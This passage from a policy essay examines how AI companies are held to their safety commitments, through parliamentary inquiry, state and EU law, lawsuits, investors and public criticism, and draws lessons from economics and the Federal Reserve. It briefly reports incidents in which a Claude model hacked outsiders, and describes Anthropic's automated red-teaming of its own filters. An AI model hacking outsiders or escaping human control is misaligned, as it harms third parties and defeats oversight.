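Even a fully independent evaluator needs specific claims to check and accepted ways to check them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until that changes, an evaluator's verdict is largely expert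 opinion, and readers need to see the evidence to know how much to trust it.

### A parliament without the evidence

*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes a hearing in the British Parliament on October 13 at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. This is close to what Bovens has in mind, because the hearing included both people who know the facts and people who have to explain themselves.

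In November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the acceleration of its research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

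Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but pointed out that those reasons did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Anthropic could reply that politicians leak, and that if it gives the report to one parliament it will have to give it to others, but it has not made either argument. The committee can criticize Anthropic in public and recommend new laws. These consequences are real, though rather distant, and the committee lacks the information it needs to judge whether either is deserved.

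### What the law requires after a change

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have made some of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory. All three sets of rules cover changes to a company's safety framework.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five working days |
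| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, and power to fine since August 2026 |

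California's law also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and it protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, a promise in a framework has some legal force until the developer removes it.

The law's weakness is that it punishes a company for breaking a commitment in its framework but lets the company remove the commitment. The attorney general can act if the company publishes no justification for the change, but the law doesn't require the justification to be convincing. A company could apparently weaken its framework, release a model the next day that the old version would have blocked, and explain the change four weeks later. A lawmaker might argue that frameworks have to change as people learn more, and that a state official is badly placed to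 decide whether a threshold for biological weapons was sensible.

A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the document that carries its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, has complained that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. OpenAI, too, has a separate document for its legal duties. A company that separates the two could withdraw a promise without facing action from the attorney general.

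The first prominent accusation under California's law came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with High ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If a court ever interprets such a framework, vague wording will help the company that wrote it.

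No regulator seems to have announced a penalty under any of these rules so far. That is unsurprising in New York, where the law is not yet in force, and in Europe, where regulators have had the power to fine for only four months. California's fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The European maximum, as a share of revenue, is at least fifteen times as high.

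Formally, the AI Office comes closest to meeting all of Bovens's conditions. It can demand information, examine models and fine companies, and it receives the frameworks without redactions. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still show in another way that it complies with the Act. However, the AI Office lacks a record of using these powers.

### Courts and attorneys general

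Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. A court can do everything Bovens requires of a forum. The case forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath and made many of their private messages public, which no outside researcher could have done.

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its word. Time limits on lawsuits are useful because memories fade and people need to be able to rely on old decisions, but they favour an organization that revises its mission gradually, because it may be too late to challenge the first change by the time the last one makes the direction obvious.

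Musk was also an unusual plaintiff. He runs a competitor, which gave him the money and the motive to sue but made it easy to doubt that he was defending the public. The public normally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so state attorneys general do that on its behalf.

In OpenAI's case they got results. The company is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both states' attorneys general reviewed its restructuring, and either could have gone to court to stop it. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Before the two officials allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, they also obtained conditions on safety:

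- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These officials could question OpenAI, judge its plan and withhold approval of a deal it badly wanted. They had this power because OpenAI started as a charity, so they have no similar power over Anthropic or Google, which were never charities. Their leverage was also strongest before they approved the deal. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the conditions work, because a committee that never halts a release might be timid or might have found nothing wrong.

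### Investors

Anthropic's shareholders gained some power over its statements when the company went public in November 2026. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Established public companies have some protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares for the first time has to be unusually careful about what it predicts.

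Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission also question companies about a prospectus before the sale, and usually publish the letters some weeks later. The letters may show why Anthropic kept changing what it wrote in its prospectus about the threshold for automated research.

Investors are poorly placed to enforce safety promises, though, because they can recover money only if they have lost it. If a company drops an expensive safeguard and its shares rise, they have no loss to sue over, even if the risk to everyone else has grown. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its shareholders slightly more power. A holder of about $2 million of its shares can sue the directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose against profit, but judges give directors wide discretion in how they do that.

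### Reputation

Everyone else can still criticize an AI organization publicly. On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the withdrawal of the promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

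The statement shows that breaking faith with supporters has consequences, at least for a company that recruits people who worry about safety. But the statement didn't stop the share sale, and its signatories would be hard to satisfy as a group. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, who presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

Public anger also falls unevenly on companies. Anthropic drew much of it by withdrawing a promise bolder than most of its rivals' and explaining its reasons at length. A company that had promised little, or had quietly edited a web page, would have given its critics less to quote. If other companies learn that lesson from the episode, they will make vaguer promises.

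AI companies sometimes answer their critics. In October Calvin published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei replied in detail. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back. Another was a draft bill that would have overridden much of the states' AI law.

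Amodei dismissed four of Calvin's complaints, including those about computing deals and custom chips, as ordinary business. He defended the changes behind the other two, the withdrawal of the promise to pause and the weaker compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including its support for SB 53 and its strong filters against biological weapons. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

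Amodei deserves credit for answering, and he wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. But he could have ignored Calvin, and he conceded nothing on the two complaints about Anthropic's promises. By listing sacrifices, he also answered a slightly different question, since a company can do a great deal for safety and still owe people an explanation for a promise it dropped.

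### A test for a justified revision

Since no forum reliably does the whole job, readers often have to judge a revision for themselves. Five questions help:

1. Did the organization announce the change before it needed it? If it rewrites a rule in the week that the rule would have stopped a release, the release is probably the reason.
2. Did it name the assumption that failed? "Circumstances have changed" would justify any revision at all. "We expected governments to act by now" is a claim that others can check against what the organization said when it made the promise.
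3. Did it show the old text beside the new? Most readers won't compare two long documents, and companies' own summaries leave out most of the material changes.
4. Did it bear some of the cost? A company that relaxes a promise and saves money by it has an obvious motive. It can make its explanation more believable by giving up something else, such as money for safety research or control over who does the measuring.
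5. Did it consult an outsider who was free to object in public? A board that approves every change is a weak substitute.

A revision can pass this test and still be a mistake. An organization that learns of a sudden danger may also have no time to announce a change in advance. The fourth question can make honest organizations look bad when their promises really were pointless, because dropping a pointless promise should save money.

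MIRI's 2024 change of strategy does well on most of these questions, because the institute said openly that it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, explained what it would do instead and lost researchers as a result. Google's 2025 removal of its weapons pledge does badly, because the company named no expectation that had proved wrong and stood to win defence contracts from the change.

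## Commitments that survive a wrong forecast

People who relied on a promise lose something when a company revises it, however well the company explains the change. Companies would do better to write promises that don't need revising every time a forecast fails. Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s, because governments and central banks also make promises they later have reasons to break.

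### Why promises become expensive

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of houses on a flood plain to explain time inconsistency, in which a promise worth making stops being worth keeping. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it says it won't pay for dams and levees. But people know that the government will think the houses worth protecting once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the levees. The government makes a sensible choice at each step and still gets the result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

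Their other short example, patents, is closer to a safety promise. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent things. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone copy it. An AI company that promises to pause also gets much of the benefit early, in recruits and goodwill, while most of the sacrifice comes later.

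Nobody in these examples has made a bad forecast. Kydland and Prescott stress that their argument does not depend on ignorance about the timing or strength of a policy's effects. A forecasting error is a separate problem, but it adds to the temptation to break a promise because it can make an easy promise hard to keep.

Suppose a company has promised not to build a dangerous model without a safeguard, and breaking the promise would hurt it as much as a three-month delay, through lost staff, customers and reputation. The company is better off waiting if the safeguard will be two months late, but not if it will be five months late. The promise therefore survives only delays of up to three months. A company that expected no delay could have made the promise sincerely, and might not have thought of it as a sacrifice.

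Some managers would keep their word whatever the consequences, but outsiders can't count on that. To make a promise last, the company has to either shorten the delay that a forecasting error causes or increase what it would lose by breaking the promise.

### An early arrival and a late one

Suppose a company forecasts that a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Progress is steady, so AI is halfway to the capability after half the time it takes to arrive. The table compares how three possible promises work out if the capability arrives ten months early or a year late.

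| Promise | Capability arrives in month 14 | Capability arrives in month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the safeguard by month 24 | 10 months exposed | Safeguard ready 12 months before anyone needs it |
| Start building the safeguard when AI is halfway to the capability | Work starts in month 7 and ends in month 19, leaving 5 months exposed | Work starts in month 18 and ends in month 30, 6 months before anyone needs it |
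| Start at the halfway point, and pause if the safeguard isn't ready | No exposure, but 5 months' delay | No delay, and the safeguard is ready 6 months before anyone needs it |

The halfway point is a trigger, an observable condition that replaces a date as the start of a commitment. It halves the error whether progress is faster or slower than the company forecast. If progress is faster, the company reaches the halfway point sooner and so starts work on the safeguard sooner.

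The pause closes the remaining gap, but it lasts five months, and the company can keep its promise only if the delay is three months or less. To limit the delay to three months, the company would have to start work on the safeguard in month 5, when AI is about 36 percent of the way to the capability. This earlier trigger would protect against fast progress, but if progress were slow and the capability came in month 36, the safeguard would be ready about 11 months early instead of 6.

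Triggers are less useful when a safeguard takes longer to build than forecast, because they don't offset the delay. If the safeguard takes 18 months instead of 12, a company that starts in month 7 finishes in month 25, and the exposure grows from 5 months to 11.

The company also has to notice when it reaches the halfway point. If it tests its models only in months 6, 12 and 18, it will not discover until month 12 that it reached the trigger in month 7. The safeguard will then be ready in month 24, leaving the company exposed for ten months, as long as if it had promised a date.

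Uneven progress causes similar trouble. If the first half takes ten months and the second takes only four because AI has begun to speed up research, the company starts in month 10 and is exposed for eight months.

The trigger has no date, but the company used its forecast to set it at the halfway point. At the expected pace, AI reaches that point in month 12, which leaves exactly enough time to build the safeguard. A company that expected faster progress would have set the trigger before the halfway point.

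### The Federal Reserve changes from dates to a threshold

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tried both kinds of promise. After the 2008 financial crisis, it held its main interest rate close to zero and wanted people to expect low rates for years, so that they would borrow and invest. It first used vague phrases such as "for some time", then gave dates. The dates were mid-2013, then late 2014, then mid-2015, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The FOMC's forward guidance since the crisis*.

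In December 2012 the Fed replaced the date in its guidance with economic conditions. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent and that people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable. The Federal Reserve (2012) called these thresholds "consistent with its earlier date-based guidance". They were consistent because the Fed projected, as The MReport noted at the time, that the economy would not reach them until 2015.

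Unemployment then fell much faster than the Fed had expected, from 7.9 percent to 6.7 percent by February 2014, but the rest of the economy had not recovered as much. People who get discouraged and stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, as the San Francisco Fed explains, so the rate can fall without anyone finding a job. Yellen (2014) pointed out in *Labor Market Dynamics and Monetary Policy* that nearly 5 percent of the labour force was working part-time but wanted full-time work, an unusually high share for that level of unemployment. An index of 19 indicators also suggested that the falling unemployment rate somewhat overstated the recovery.

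The Fed dropped its 6.5 percent unemployment threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was only 0.2 percentage points above it. Janet Yellen, the Fed's new chair, gave the reasons in the *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). Jobs had recovered faster than the Fed expected, and inflation had been lower. She thought the threshold had worked well while unemployment was far above it, because the economy was clearly far from full employment. As unemployment approached the threshold, people wanted to know what the Fed would do next, and the Fed could not answer that with a single figure.

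The Fed did not break a promise, because it had said it would keep rates low while unemployment was above the threshold, but never that it would raise them once unemployment fell below it. It had called the figure a guidepost, according to Fortune's *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore* (2014). But Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of the Fed's rate-setting committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. The Federal Reserve (2014) published his objection, with his name, in the statement announcing the change. AI companies could do the same when a board member votes against weakening a safety policy.

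The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, so the last date it had given, mid-2015, was a fairly good guide. The unemployment threshold was a worse one, because unemployment fell below it well over a year before the Fed was ready to act. The date's accuracy was partly luck, since the Fed had already moved its dates twice. But a trigger is better than a date only if its measure keeps tracking what people care about, so choosing a trigger also requires a forecast.

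Anthropic had similar trouble with its quick tests of biological knowledge, which stopped being informative once its models passed them.

### What each tool can and can't fix

A company can combine triggers with several other tools. Each helps with a different mistake.

| Tool | Mistake it helps with | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The capability comes earlier or later than forecast | The measurement comes late, or stops tracking the danger |
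| Early-warning margin | The tests are less exact than expected | Progress speeds up inside the margin, or false alarms make people ignore it |
| Costly escape clause | An emergency that nobody foresaw | The company finds a cheaper way out |
| Promise conditional on rivals' conduct | Rivals are less careful than expected | Nobody can check on the rivals, or every company waits for the others |
| Scheduled review | Circumstances change gradually | Something goes wrong between reviews, or the reviewers miss it |
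| Outside consent to changes | The company becomes less willing to keep its word | The outsider is too weak to refuse, or blocks a change that would improve safety |
| Separate lists of goals and promises | The company can achieve less than it hoped | Everything difficult ends up on the list of goals |

A company that sets its margin in compute is also forecasting how fast compute will grow. If compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a company crosses the 2023 policy's sixfold margin in just under ten months. If compute grows ninefold every six months, it takes less than five. A safeguard that takes a year to build would need a ninefold margin at the ordinary pace and an 81-fold margin at the faster one.

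Better measurements can help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) advised Anthropic to look beyond its staff surveys and report other evidence that would show acceleration earlier. Most models inside a very wide margin will be harmless, and staff who have seen many false alarms may not react to a real one.

**Escape clauses.** In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is. The government can dismiss the banker, but doing so hurts the government. In ordinary times, the harm outweighs the benefit, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme crisis, dismissal would be worthwhile, so the banker follows the government's wishes to avoid it, which allows a flexible response when it matters most.

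An AI company could imitate this by agreeing to pay a large sum to independent safety researchers whenever it used its escape clause. If the payment equaled what the company would lose from an eight-month delay, it would accept a five-month delay but use the clause to avoid a ten-month one.

However, making an escape clause hard to use achieves little if the organization can more easily amend the promise itself. Using the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy would have meant admitting the danger publicly. Anthropic never used it, and rewrote the policy instead.

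In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann later developed a theory in which an audience punishes broken commitments. An AI company's audience would be its staff, customers, investors and critics, who can only punish a change they notice.

A company that fears being the only one to slow down can make its promises depend on what its rivals do, but each extra rival makes the condition harder to meet. If a company will act only when five competitors all have strong safeguards, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of having them, the condition holds about a third of the time. If two companies each promise to match the other, both keep their promises even if neither does anything. A company may also have to judge its rivals from very little information, as OpenAI would under the trigger in its Charter.

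Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains one conditional promise that would mostly survive a wrong forecast. If Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

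In each of its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic has to list any changes to its Roadmap and any goals it missed. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. This check does not assess whether the procedures made anyone safer.

The August 2026 report shows that a reporting schedule can bring a lapse to light but can't ensure that this happens promptly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic disclosed in the report that the filters had been off for eleven months. A company that published only good news might never have mentioned this. But Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the eleven-month lapse was almost certainly under way when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026.

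Requiring **outside consent** to change a commitment is the most direct answer to time inconsistency, because the outsider doesn't gain when the company breaks its promise. Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy without the agreement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring had much more power than the Trust.

A milder version is a notice period. Suppose the company in the worked example must announce any weakening of its promise six months in advance. If it gives notice in month 14, when it reaches the capability, it can't weaken the promise until month 20. By then the safeguard has been ready for a month, so giving notice was pointless. A company that foresees the problem can still give notice in month 8, but regulators and its own staff then have six months to object. Somebody outside the company would have to enforce the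 notice period, or the company could abolish it on the same day as the promise.

A company that lists its goals separately from its promises can aim high without risking a broken promise, and readers know which statements to rely on. Anthropic now has both lists, but some of the remaining promises commit it to little. Williams and Freund report that, for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which is a promise to try. Mowshowitz objects that, for model releases, Anthropic promises little more than to make a good argument, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

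### How the Roadmap has done

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best available test of publishing goals instead of promises. It began in February 2026 with eight goals, each with a target date and some with a stated level of confidence. Anthropic has since added two follow-up security projects and two policy goals, for a total of twelve. *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording of any goal Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed.

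Seven of the twelve have an outcome so far.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | Met on March 29 |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Met by April 2, with two projects |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Not stated | Met by July 8 |
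| Build a prototype that can verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Not stated | Met |
| List what an extremely secure way of working would require, with costs | May 15, 2026, then September 30 | Not stated | Postponed, then mostly met |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired on October 19, partly unmet |
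| Match outside hackers at finding ways past Anthropic's own filters | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Met on October 6 |

Anthropic says it completed six commitments and retired one, and it doesn't describe any as missed. By a stricter count, it clearly met three by their original dates, reported two more as complete a day and a week after their dates, postponed one by four and a half months, and partly missed one.

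The most impressive result is the last in the table, which came almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its filters and compared its attacks with the best ones by outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic designed and graded the comparison itself, and it reports results only for biological weapons, although the original goal also mentioned chemical ones.

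Other goals required less. To meet the data goal, Anthropic only had to write a report, which outsiders can't read. It had also promised to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it wouldn't, explaining that it was already working on the problem and that another deadline would not help.

Anthropic postponed the secure-working project ten days before it was due, to put the staff on more urgent security work. A flexible list is meant to allow such changes, and the reason may well be good. But almost any overworked team could give the same reason, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic is keeping to its aim of not lowering goals merely because it can't reach them. In May, Anthropic also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near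 future. It finished the project without doing much on physical security.

The retired goal is the hardest to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught, and stopped running the check routinely. If the check was useless, dropping it was sensible, and a binding rule to keep it would have wasted people's time. But the check may have found nothing new because it was a poor check. Anthropic admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

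Readers can learn very little from Anthropic's stated confidence in its goals. Anthropic met both of the goals it was highly confident about, but it didn't define "high" and "moderate" with numbers, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Giving percentages would fix this and have no downside.

Five goals remain open in the version of the Roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published on October 19:

- the policy proposal on embedded evaluators, due on December 15, 2026
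- AI that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, due on January 1, 2027
- the central records of AI development, also due on January 1
- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one, due on January 15
- a long list of general security improvements, due on July 1, 2027

In October, Anthropic made the last of these more demanding by adding the security of its data centres and computing platforms.

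In the Roadmap, Anthropic also forecast that AI might dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have finished most of its goals by then, including the automated investigations and the central records. In November 2026, seven weeks before those two goals were due, it told investors that it had already met its threshold for this kind of acceleration. This is a small version of the first promise in the worked example, where a company sets a date for its safeguards and the capability comes early. Anthropic's determination relied partly on models it had not yet released, so the real gap may turn out shorter if the company finishes both goals on time.

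### Flexible goals or binding rules

The argument for flexibility is that companies know too little to write good rules. In Kydland and Prescott's main argument, the government knows what it wants and what its policies will do, but an AI company writing a rule in 2023 had to guess which tests would work, which safeguards would matter and what its rivals would do. When a rule turns out wrong, staff may follow its wording while neglecting a greater danger that nobody listed. Orphanides (1999), studying a central bank, found that when the flexibility of discretion has some benefit, a rule is best only under certain circumstances.

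If the Fed had bound itself to raise interest rates as soon as unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, it would have made borrowing more expensive in 2014 while millions of people still wanted more work. Rigid rules can also discourage companies from promising anything. A company that expects critics to treat every promise as permanent has a reason to make only trivial ones. Karnofsky also argues that people work harder on goals they think they can achieve.

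The argument for binding rules is that the people given flexibility will be under pressure to use it. When a promise becomes hard to keep, a company's managers have rivals to beat and investors to satisfy, and even honest managers can nearly always find a respectable reason not to keep it. Kydland and Prescott write that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", meaning one who chooses the best option at each point, but the overall result is worse than if the policymaker had been bound by a rule.

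A flexible promise is also less useful to everyone else. A rival can't safely slow down in return for a promise that may be gone next year, and an engineer can't sensibly choose an employer because of it. If companies used their flexibility mainly to correct mistakes, one might expect them to tighten their promises about as often as they loosened them, but Zhu's comparison suggests that they mostly loosen them. Forecasts that all erred in the same direction could also explain this imbalance. However, capabilities that arrived early should have been a reason to tighten at least some promises.

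The arguments for revising a promise and for keeping it are both strong, but they apply best to different parts of the promise. A list of required safeguards can go out of date within months, so there is a good case for letting a company change it. A rule that outsiders will measure a model's abilities, or that the company will give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, depends much less on when a capability arrives. A bad forecast is seldom a good reason to drop such rules, and a company that wants to drop them should have to explain what else has changed.

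A company could follow every procedural rule and still release a dangerous model, so it also needs some limit on what it will build or release. That limit will rest on a forecast. The company can reduce the damage from a bad forecast by using an early trigger, testing often and leaving a wide margin. If it still has to wait longer than it expected, it will keep its promise only if breaking it would be worse for the company than waiting. The company should not be the only one who decides the consequences of breaking it.
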